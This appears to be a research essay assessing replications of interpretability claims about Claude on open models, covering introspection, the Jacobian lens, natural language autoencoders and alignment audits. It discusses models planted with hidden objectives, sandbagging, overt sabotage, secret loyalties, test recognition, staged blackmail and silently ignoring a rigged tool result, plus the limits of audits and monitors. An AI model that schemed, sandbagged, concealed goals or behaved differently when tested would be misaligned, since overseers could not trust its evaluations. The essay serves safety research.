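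More importantly, the researcher had injected the patterns only at layers 70 to 100 of Llama's 126, to match the depth that worked on Claude. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same model with 821 concepts at layers 20 to 90. Llama did best at layer 30, where it reported an injection in 31.7 per cent of coherent responses and named the right concept in 12.9 per cent. It reported no injections in 50 controls. At layer 80, it named the right concept in only 0.7 per cent of coherent responses. At that rate, 400 trials would produce about three successes, and probably fewer under the stricter rules of the first study, so a score of zero is unsurprising. The two studies' results are consistent for the later layers.

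The 12.9 per cent is not directly comparable with Claude's 20 per cent, because Lederman and Mahowald did not require the model to name the concept immediately. Llama's most common wrong guess was "apple", which made up 21.3 per cent of its wrong answers and 74.8 per cent of those from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the models can detect that something is unusual but cannot identify it. On this view, a correct answer comes from the steering itself, which makes the model more likely to say the injected word.

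Another experiment supports this. The researchers put the injected word into the model's own earlier reply, in place of the original "Ok". At layer 40, this raised Llama's rate of correct naming from 8.1 to 17.4 per cent and its rate of detection from 28.7 to 36.5 per cent. The visible word helped the model more with naming the concept than with noticing the injection.

Even the detection needs careful controls. With an injection at layer 30, Qwen answered yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 per cent when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald found a real effect only at layers where Qwen reported injections in itself clearly more often than it answered yes to these other questions.

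Other work on open models suggests that a model can form the signal without reporting it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured how an injection changed the probability of "yes" inside Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much smaller model, instead of relying on its answers. The signal was strong in later layers but dropped sharply just before the output. Lederman and Mahowald found the same suppression in larger models. When a model answered no, an injection often made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" in the middle layers, but the last layers reversed this.

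Macar and colleagues concluded that models are capable of more introspection than they show by default. They found features that seem to gate what the model reports, and suppressing them improved detection. They also cite Rivera and Africa, who used a small amount of extra training to teach a model to detect steering with up to 95.5 per cent accuracy. This shows that a model can learn the skill, but not that it already had it.

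These results have little bearing on the claim that Opus 4 and 4.1 pass the test about 20 per cent of the time at the best settings. Tests on two open models with hundreds of concepts give good support to the broader claim that some language models, not only Claude, can notice an injection. The failed Llama attempt counts against the claim that any large chat model will do this when researchers inject a concept two thirds of the way through the model, and Lederman and Mahowald's low rates in the same layers confirm this. Their results also count against the claim that Llama and Qwen recognise which concept they have received. That question is still open for Claude, and only Anthropic can check whether Claude's wrong guesses are also "apple".

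### The Jacobian lens

The second case is a larger claim, with many more attempts to reproduce it. In July 2026 Anthropic published a method for finding words in a model's activations that it has not output. The simplest earlier method, the *logit lens*, treats activations from a middle layer as if they came from the last layer and uses them to score every possible token. It works well in late layers, but earlier layers encode information differently, so the result is often gibberish.

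Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, added a translation step and called the result the *Jacobian lens*. They calculate how a tiny change to each number in the middle layer would change each number in the final layer, for the current token and all later ones. They then average these effects over 1,000 passages of text. Suppose that raising one middle-layer number by 0.01 raises a final number by 0.02 in one passage and lowers it by 0.01 in another. The effects per unit are 2 and −1, so the average is 0.5. A table J holds all these averages. If h is the list from the middle layer, and W is the table the model itself uses to score tokens, the lens gives

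scores = W J h

apart from a rescaling step before W. If J leaves h unchanged, the result is the logit lens. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that h makes the model more likely to say, now or later, averaged over many contexts.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers.

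Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to a *global workspace*. In that neuroscientific theory, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared space that all of them can read. The researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences, but they argue that the words the lens finds play a similar role, because Claude can report them, hold them in mind on request, reason with them and use them for many tasks, while routine processing bypasses them. For example, the team gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped its representation of "Spanish" for "French". Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

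### An invited review

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a competitor, to write a public review, and gave him an early draft. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda assessed four claims separately. He was persuaded that models store intermediate steps in a kind of working memory, and that the Jacobian lens finds them better than the logit lens. He was somewhat persuaded that the lens is useful in practice, mainly for suggesting hypotheses, though he expected many false positives. He had no strong opinion on whether the working memory is like a global workspace.

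Nanda considered simpler explanations for the results. When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, Claude might not reason from champagne to France to Paris. The direction for "Paris" might be roughly the sum of a "France" direction and a "capital city" direction, so swapping "France" would change the answer without any intermediate step. If so, swapping "France" and swapping "Paris" should take effect at about the same depth in the network. Gurnee and colleagues had found that swaps of the intermediate word took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swaps of the answer, so Nanda thought this explanation unlikely for Claude.

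He had more doubts about a safety experiment in which the team removed representations such as "fake" and "fictional", which seemed to reflect Claude's recognition of a staged test. Claude then behaved worse. Nanda pointed out that the removal may simply stop the model from writing those words, which could change its behavior because what a model has already written affects what it does next. He still expected some real effect, because the original model never resorted to blackmail, even when it did not mention a test.

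Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, then replicated the method on Qwen 3.6 27B. They averaged over 25 passages instead of 1,000 because Anthropic's tests had shown that ten were nearly as good.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Find and swap an English word while the model answers in another language | Replicated |
| Find the correct spelling of a misspelled word | Replicated |
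| Find an unnamed idea that a passage suggests | Low scores, but judged a success on inspection |
| Hold a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Change what the model reports by swapping concepts | Weak but positive |
| Sort the layers into distinct blocks | Similar, but less clean |
| Swap the middle step of a two-step factual question | Some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better |
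| Find and change a planned rhyme | Failed |
| Find the steps of a sum | Failed |

Nanda wrote that the core claims had replicated. That is fair for the claim that the lens finds relevant unspoken words, but it overstates the evidence for the claim about reasoning. He had found the swaps in multi-step reasoning even more compelling than the other results on Claude, and had said that the poetry and arithmetic examples in particular had no good alternative explanation. On Qwen, the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and the two-step questions could not rule out the simpler explanation of France and Paris. He thought those questions had been too easy, and that the other failures could plausibly be due to a mistake by his team or to a weaker model. Neither explanation has been tested, so the Qwen results add little to the evidence for working memory in multi-step reasoning.

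The replication took little work. A coding agent did most of it well when given the paper, although Nanda recommends checking the agent's work. His team also built a lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model from four passages in about an hour on eight H200 chips, but did not check it thoroughly. Others have since released ready-made lenses, including *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* for several open models and *jspace-lenses* for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

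Testing a substitute model can also uncover something that tests on the original would miss. The lens can only find concepts that are a single token, and some Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary stand for a whole phrase. Nanda's team saw tokens meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences, such as puns and lines of verse that look like prose. Steering against these tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun. The team hand-picked the prompts and calls the finding preliminary, but it suggests that models represent what they are doing as well as what they are thinking about.

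### Which claims hold on other models

The best-supported claim is that the Jacobian lens finds unspoken intermediate words at earlier layers than the logit lens does. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, tests this on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. "Spiders" tops the Jacobian lens's list from layer 22, while "spider" appears in the logit lens only after layer 26. A programmer working on a laptop found the same pattern on four models with up to about 9 billion parameters and published the code as *JLence*. In Gemma 2 9B, on a question about the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" reached the top of the Jacobian lens's list six layers before it topped the logit lens's.

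The apparent refutation in *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* does not measure whether the Jacobian lens finds intermediate steps. It compares how well lenses predict the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 layers of GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that their lens was the worst of three at this on Claude, which they consider a virtue because a lens that skips ahead to the answer hides the steps before it. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the next few tokens, which is closer to its purpose. These results suggest that it is a poor tool for GPT-2, though the logit lens is known to work unusually well on that model.

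The claim that one representation serves many tasks has weaker support. In Claude, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers for the capital, language and continent. In a wider set of 192 swaps, the intended answer ranked first 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. The laptop reproduction got the France result on all three models it reports, and its programmer also asked about Germany as a control. In Qwen2.5 7B the answer for Germany stayed the same. In Gemma 2 9B the probability of "Beijing" as Germany's capital rose to 0.72, so the swap had replaced something closer to "European country" than "France". A swap can produce the right answer even when the representation's label is misleading, as Ronge and colleagues found with "coffee" and "coffin".

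The claim that routine processing bypasses the workspace failed in the same reproduction. When the programmer swapped Spanish for French, the model named the wrong language, as Claude had, but it also started writing in French. Removing the workspace directions from Gemma 2 9B reduced its performance on multi-step reasoning by 35.6 per cent, compared with 31.8 per cent for removing the same number of random directions. *JLence* lists this as one failure against five successes, but one of the five is a check that the code is correct and another is a set of anecdotes. The programmer suggests that the effect may need a larger model, and also used a cruder method than Anthropic's to remove the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues had not claimed that the result holds for small models, and wrote that they do not know how the workspace changes with model size.

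Their title is less careful, since it refers to "language models" in general. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes this a central objection in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*. Gurnee and colleagues divided Sonnet 4.5's layers into three blocks: an early one without readable words, a middle one that acts as the workspace, and a late one that prepares the output. Hoel points to an analysis of open models, by someone at the AI company Prime Intellect, in which these sharp blocks do not appear. Many of the open models can reason in several steps, and if they do so without the blocks, the blocks can't be necessary for that kind of reasoning.

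Gurnee and colleagues had acknowledged that the blocks are less sharp in some models and that plotting only some of the layers exaggerates them. Hoel warns that his analysis is early and not an exact replication. But Nanda's team also found four or five overlapping blocks in Qwen, rather than three. These results are good evidence against the claim that language models in general have three sharply separated stages, but they leave open whether Sonnet 4.5 does.

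Hoel's other objection would stand even if every experiment replicated. The lens picks out representations by their effect on what the model will say, so it is unsurprising that the model can report them. He argues that a theory cannot fail if it equates consciousness with reportable information and is then tested by looking for reportable information. He adds that the researchers set the boundary of the late block after seeing the data, which they admit.

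This is a strong objection to using the lens as a test of consciousness, but a weaker one against the claim about working memory. The lens guarantees that the "ant" direction makes "ant" more likely, but not that swapping it in will produce "6". Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop the workspace theory, read the evidence much more favourably than Hoel. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they report close similarities between Claude's workspace and the human one. They wrote it after several rounds of discussion with Lindsey, while Anthropic was still revising its own paper, partly in response to their questions. They disagree with Hoel about what the theory requires, and no replication on Qwen or Llama will settle that.

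### Better lenses

Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether Claude's early layers lack readable words or whether the researchers' lens fails to read them. Outsiders made progress on this question with open models. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a lens that treats some parts of the model as constant when calculating its averages, so that errors build up less from layer to layer. In a question about the capital of the country sushi comes from, the new lens showed "Japan" on the word "sushi" at layer 2, while the original showed it only at layer 14. The new lens was no better than the original on the smallest models and had the greatest advantage on the largest, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

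The team also removed the directions each lens had found for the intermediate word and counted how many answers became wrong. Removing the new lens's directions made more answers wrong in nearly all the models, which suggests that those directions are closer to what the models use. In these models, at least, the early layers contain readable words that the original lens missed.

The new lens also reduced the number of distinct blocks found in Qwen 3.6 27B from four or five to two or three. Part of the disagreement between Qwen and Claude may therefore come from the lens. But if the number of blocks depends on the lens, the original account of Sonnet 4.5 is also less certain.

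In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) included the outsiders' change in the J++ lens, an Anthropic fellowship project described in *Circuits Updates*. They also sorted activations into groups, calculated a separate table for each group, and gave little weight to the groups that produced noise. They report that their lens finds intermediate words more reliably than either earlier version, and they released the code. Within about three months, outsiders had found a weakness in a company's method, fixed it on open models and seen the company adopt the fix.

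### How to make a failure informative

When a replication on a substitute model fails, a faulty implementation is the easiest explanation to rule out. The laptop programmer checked that the code gave exactly the logit lens when J left the activations unchanged, and that the effects it calculated matched those of real small changes to within about 2 per cent. The GPT-2 tester ran the same two checks, so a bug in the lens is unlikely to explain either failure. Nanda's team got several of Anthropic's tests to work with its own lens, which makes a bug there unlikely too, but the team could still have made a mistake in the poetry or arithmetic experiments.

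It is harder to tell whether a test failed because the substitute model is too limited or because the claim is false. An outsider can test models of several sizes from one family and see whether the effect grows with size, as the advantage of the improved lens did. The Germany control held in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but failed in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, so it shows no such trend, though the two families differ in more than size. The substitute's architecture can also matter. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applies the method to models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, and suggests that a failure of the lens there may reveal something about the architecture.

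Companies could remove much of the doubt themselves. Gurnee and colleagues released their code and prompts, which helped outsiders work quickly, but they ran the experiments in their paper on Claude. If they had also run the main experiments on an open model and published the scores, an outsider who got a lower score on that model would know the implementation was at fault. An outsider who matched the scores could move on to new conditions.

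A company could also repeat an outsider's controls on its own closed model. Anthropic could ask Claude about Germany after replacing "France" with "China", or count how often Claude guesses "apple" when it names the wrong injected concept. Neither test would require Anthropic to share any parameters.

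## Do audits that use interpretability find what they should

Nobody knows for certain what Claude represents internally, so arguments over failed replications on Llama and Qwen are hard to settle. Researchers can test an audit against a known answer by planting a flaw in a model and counting how often the auditor finds it. Anthropic, its research fellows and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have all run tests of this kind.

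### Planted flaws, unknown flaws and clean results

A company might want an audit to find a planted flaw, find a flaw nobody knew about, or support the claim that a model has no serious flaw. Before a release, it mostly wants the last.

Tests on planted flaws produce a success rate. Discoveries of unknown flaws don't. An auditor can often confirm a discovery afterwards, for instance by locating the training data that caused it, but nobody can count the flaws that stayed hidden. The value of a clean result depends on how likely the audit was to find a flaw if there was one. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that the model has a serious flaw, and s the chance that the audit finds it. If the audit never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the probability that the flaw is there is

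p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden problem, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would detect the problem 90 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If it would detect the problem only 15 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to 8.6 per cent.

Tests on planted flaws measure how often audits find planted flaws, and the rate for real ones could be much lower. Planting a flaw takes a short, concentrated burst of training, which may leave traces that an accidental flaw would not. Researchers can only plant flaws they have thought of. The auditor in a test also knows there is a flaw to find, and a grader who knows the answer decides whether the auditor has found it.

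### The auditing game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes the best-known test, a blind auditing game. Companies train chat models partly with a *reward model*, a program that scores answers in place of a human judge. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 things that reward models supposedly like. Some were harmless, such as chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as avoiding advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

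Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three of them had the model's parameters and training data, and they found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it.

That result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it looks, because the successful teams also had access to the training data, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write was crucial to their success. In a follow-up by Bricken and colleagues, AI auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the flawed model, including the invented documents, and failed with one trained on text without them. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for documents that revealed the flaw. A company can search its own training data, but a real flaw may not come from any particular document.

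Outsiders could not examine the original model, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built a copy from Llama 3.3 70B and released it. Marks and colleagues had tried two ways of getting the original model to write outside its usual role as an assistant, and these revealed something about reward models in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples. On the finished Llama copy, both rates were close to zero.

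The replicators then used an existing sparse autoencoder for Llama that had not been trained on the invented documents. Among the 20 features most active at the start of the model's replies, one fired wherever the model showed one of its habits, such as quoting a country's population in brackets or recommending a film. It also fired on the invented documents. In the original Llama, the same feature fired mostly on chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor reading its ordinary label would have had little reason to investigate it. The replicators ran no blind game, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't already have the answer.

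Releasing the model did let others try. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, a small follow-up, found a signal that held up across independently released datasets, but only when the model's replies were analyzed alone. Averaging over the whole conversation removed the signal.

### Turning activations into text and back

Natural language autoencoders were supposed to remove the dependence on training data. In these, one copy of the model describes an activation and a second copy, the *reconstructor*, tries to rebuild it from the description. If h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, the pair's score is

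1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is the score of a reconstructor that ignores the text and always gives the average activation.

The formula doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the text became gibberish while the score kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers now start by training both copies on guesses from Claude Opus 4.5, which reads passages and guesses what a language model would be attending to at the point where each one stops. They admit that the prompt for this step "deliberately leads the witness". To check whether the two copies were using a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry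 most of the information.

### What the method found in Claude Opus 4.6

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Korean or Arabic. In one such transcript, descriptions of the model's activations referred to the user as someone whose first language was "really" Russian, well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the team to look for, and find, faulty training data in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers were still in the original language. This is the best evidence that the method works in a real audit, since the flaw was unknown and the cause matched what the descriptions had suggested, but only Anthropic can look at the data.

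In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, relied on that answer, and registered a conflict only as it replied. An attribution graph supported the first part, showing that features for "ends in 91" were already active on the question. The two methods work differently, so their agreement is some evidence that this part is right, even though one company built both.

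The claim that Claude privately recognises tests is much harder to check, because nobody can observe what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that should affect the belief. They compared tests with real use, rewrote test questions to look more natural, and steered Claude's representation of being tested up and down. The readings moved in the predicted direction each time, although some of the differences produced by rewriting were too small to distinguish from noise.

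For each transcript, the researchers took 50 random tokens from Claude's responses and flagged the transcript if the description of any of those tokens referred to a test. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, Claude had never said it suspected a test. They also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work inside Anthropic, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

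In the blackmail test, the method flagged fewer transcripts than a plain reading of Claude's reasoning did. This may be partly because it sampled only fifty tokens from a response thousands of tokens long, but on tokens right beside where Claude had written down its suspicion, the descriptions also failed to mention a test. Since the method can miss a suspicion that Claude has put in writing, finding none is not very reassuring. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings to compare evaluations, and warn against treating them as the actual rate at which Claude believes it is being tested.

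### The score on the planted flaw

Anthropic's announced success rate of 12 to 15 per cent comes from audits of the model in the auditing game. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to establish in its report that the model knew its habits exploited errors in reward models. A typical winning agent got the model to show a habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that labelled the habit a known bias of reward models. The autoencoder helped agents connect a habit with its motive, but it did not significantly raise the number of habits they found. Ordinary sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

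One design choice favours the tool. The researchers trained their autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the model because an earlier Anthropic study had located a feature for reward-model bias there. When they trained autoencoders two thirds of the way through, the depth they used for their main quality evaluations, the descriptions named individual habits but not the motive. Someone auditing a model with an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose, and training autoencoders on several layers would multiply the cost and the number of descriptions to sift.

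Repeating a weak audit isn't an easy remedy either. If each attempt independently has a 15 per cent chance of success, 16 attempts have a 93 per cent chance of at least one success. But the company will also have about 14 wrong reports, and no grader to tell it which reports are right.

Plain search sometimes did better than interpretability tools. Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, often found them almost immediately, and the autoencoder added nothing. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they expected to find the cause in the later stages of training and spent their time there.

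### Outside tests of the descriptions

Anthropic released its training code and ready-made autoencoders for several open models, so outsiders can test the method. The main stage of training the autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, by AlexWortega, reproduced the method on a smaller model with 1.7 billion parameters.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports the most damaging result, from experiments on Qwen2.5 7B in which the testers altered the first-step guesses before training. The autoencoder coped fairly well with irrelevant statements. But when it started from entirely implausible ones, it reached nearly the same reconstruction score while 99.3 per cent of what it wrote was implausible. A good score therefore doesn't show that a description is true, and part of what makes the descriptions sensible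 must come from Claude's guesses at the start. The result weakens any description supported only by a good reconstruction score. It doesn't refute the Russian example, which Anthropic confirmed from the training data.

The descriptions are particularly weak on names. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that most of the named entities in the descriptions for Qwen 3.6 27B were false. Adding a reward for names that appear in the text the model was reading reduced these errors without losing the information needed for reconstruction, though the test covered one model and counted only exact matches. Anthropic had already found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about its details, and that true claims were more likely to recur from one token to the next. None of these checks covers the descriptions' claims about the model's reasoning.

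### Interpretability tools against plain questioning

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditing tools on a much larger set of planted flaws. It used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each attempt with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

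| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Asking the model to write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
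| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to activations. Five tools that use activations modestly raised the average success rate, from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, on some of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. They barely changed the rate on comparable models that had learned from example conversations, and on the hardest models, tools that had helped elsewhere often made results worse. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens were of little use on any of the models.

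The difference between the two groups of models suggests that interpretability tools partly detect signs that a behavior was planted. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues, who found that simple interpretability techniques could recover the training material of some models trained on documents. The original auditing game also used documents.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap. A tool could produce good evidence when tested alone but still fail to help the agent, because the agent used it too little, couldn't separate the evidence from the noise, or didn't turn the evidence into the right guess. A better auditor than Haiku 4.5, which was a modest choice, might close some of that gap. The comparison did not include natural language autoencoders, which came out three months later, but a related tool that answers questions about activations was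 among the best two of the five tools tested.

Supporters of interpretability can fairly object that *AuditBench* favours conversation. A model trained to flatter will flatter the auditor, so anyone who talks to it for long enough may notice. The argument for looking inside a model rests on flaws that don't appear in conversation during a test, and the benchmark provides little evidence about those. It does show that a company can't assume that access to activations improves an audit.

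The benchmark also can't show that a clean audit result is reliable. Even if an audit found all 14 behaviours, that would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a miss rate of up to 19 per cent for similar flaws. And because every model in the set has a flaw, the benchmark can't measure how often auditors report flaws that don't exist.

### When some of the models are innocent

Two other tests included innocent models. In the first, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a light version of Anthropic's normal release audit on five models. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work and made no effort to hide it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher who does the same job in real audits then had two hours to judge the models. He classified all five correctly.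 The agent's summaries and scores singled out only one of the three saboteurs, because averaging obscured the incriminating conversations it had flagged with the other two. The test is good evidence that Anthropic would notice open sabotage by reading conversations, without any interpretability.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder test with the non-profit FAR.AI and a co-author from Anthropic. It concerned *sandbagging*, when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A company that underestimates what a model can do may release it with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two of which underperformed on some tests. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify those two.

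The blue team classified one of the five models correctly, while random guessing would have got two or three right on average. It caught one of the two underperformers, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three normal models. Reading transcripts and trying different prompts caused much of the error, because harmless oddities in the normal models looked suspicious. Probes of the activations did better, correctly indicating deception in one of the underperformers across many tests. But they also raised false alarms on normal models, and the team struggled to decide how far to trust them.

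In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and it got two of the five right. Training on a single correct worked example restored full performance in both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the others as well. A company that only needs an accurate capability score can train every model this way before testing it, as Taylor and colleagues recommend, but that won't show which ones were underperforming. They tried sparse autoencoders only after learning the answers, and say that success under those conditions is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won. The study had one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round, which is too few to estimate a detection rate.

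### What outsiders can check in a system card

A *system card* is the document a company publishes with a new model to describe how it tested the model. Outsiders can usually test the interpretability methods described in the card on open models, but they usually can't check the findings about the closed model.

Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 reports that suppressing Claude's representations of being in a test modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions. Anthropic suggests that Claude may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests, or that asking itself whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that it should not be hard to find out which is right. That may be true for Anthropic, but outsiders can't alter Claude's representations to check.

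AISI's Model Transparency Team repeated the steering method on GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, using the same staged blackmail scenario. According to Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, the team also steered with directions unrelated to tests, such as the difference between sentences about putting a book on the top shelf and on the bottom shelf. The bookshelf direction changed the rate of blackmail about as much as the direction for being in a test. When steered one way, GLM-5 usually resorted to blackmail, and when steered the other way, it often said that it was in a test and behaved well.

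The team still believes that Anthropic's experiments probably detected a real effect. But a change in behaviour under steering is weak evidence about test recognition unless it is clearly larger than the change from steering with unrelated directions, and that comparison has to be made on Claude. The finding also matters for natural language autoencoders, because one of the three checks on their readings used steering directions from the same audit of Opus 4.6.

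An evaluator can also review the company's reasoning. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, METR read an unredacted version of Anthropic's risk report, saw a draft of the company's internal critique and asked Anthropic staff more than two dozen questions. METR accepted that the alignment assessment, including its interpretability work, had found no evidence of dangerous goals. It marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from this kind of assessment. It worried that the model could recognise tests, and pointed to misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

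Anthropic revised its report in response to the review, and METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. Anthropic also privately disclosed that one of its experiments on covert behaviour had methodological problems, which made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems elsewhere. But METR was reviewing documents and answers and could not rerun the interpretability work. Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication, which METR hopes to narrow in future.

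The deepest access to closed models that evaluators have described is mostly to the models' written reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw reasoning. This unusually generous access lets an evaluator see whether a model writes about deceiving its users or being in a test. But reasoning is output, so this is not white-box access, and METR could not use it to confirm a claim about features or activations.

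The most informative example comes from an earlier project between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo Research wrote with the organisation AVERI, describes how the partners both read and edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The experiment showed that o3 behaved better partly because its reasoning mentioned a test.

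The experiment could not detect a model that recognises a test without writing so. This seems to matter, because Anthropic reported signs of unwritten recognition in 6.5 per cent of cases for Claude Mythos Preview, and written recognition in 0.8 per cent. An outside evaluator would need the model's activations to check the larger figure. Apollo Research argues that evaluators should get activations by default wherever there is reason to suspect that a model recognises tests. It also argues that outside evaluators should normally have access equivalent to what a company's own testers rely on.

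## Who else would check these claims without grants

Academics, rival companies and people with rented chips have already exposed many errors in interpretability claims, and few of them seem to have had a grant for the purpose. This counts against the fourth premise of the philanthropic argument, that nobody will check these claims well enough unless donors pay. Evaluators who want to read a company's activations, however, still need somebody to pay their salaries.

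### The argument from incentives

Open Philanthropy made the general case for funding independent checks in *How the Institute for Replication is Making Social Science More Robust and Reliable* (Klemin, October 2025). The article explains why the funder supports the institute, a non-profit that retests studies from leading economics journals. Such studies influence how governments and charities spend money, but "commercial actors lack the incentives to ensure that academic research is reliable". Ordinary science funders don't fill the gap, because they score proposals partly on novelty. Abel Brodeur, the institute's founder, recalled that his applications scored zero for novelty, which was enough to get them rejected. Journal editors are reluctant too, since a replication may discredit something they published.

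A finding about a paper's reliability is useful to everybody but hard to charge for. Once someone shows that a paper is wrong, every reader can stop relying on it, including those who paid nothing for the check. Someone whose decision depends heavily on a particular paper may still pay. In 2022, Open Philanthropy hired the institute to check research on immigration, public health and telecommunications before deciding on grants that relied on it.

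An AI company that uses an interpretability finding to decide whether to release a model is in a similar position. It has a reason to check the finding because it would suffer if the finding were wrong. But its own losses would be only part of the harm, since a dangerous model would also hurt people outside the company. The company also has little reason to publish an embarrassing result. Open Philanthropy's argument therefore applies to interpretability in a weaker form. Companies will probably check less than the public would want and tell the public less than they know.

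### What companies do for themselves

Roe set out his plans for a replication team in *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*. A reader objected that AI companies already do much of this work, because they will adopt a safety technique if it is useful and will have to benchmark it internally first, which amounts to a replication. The reader thought the same was likely for important interpretability papers, as long as several companies have teams in the area, and advised Roe to work out where the market fails before trying to correct it.

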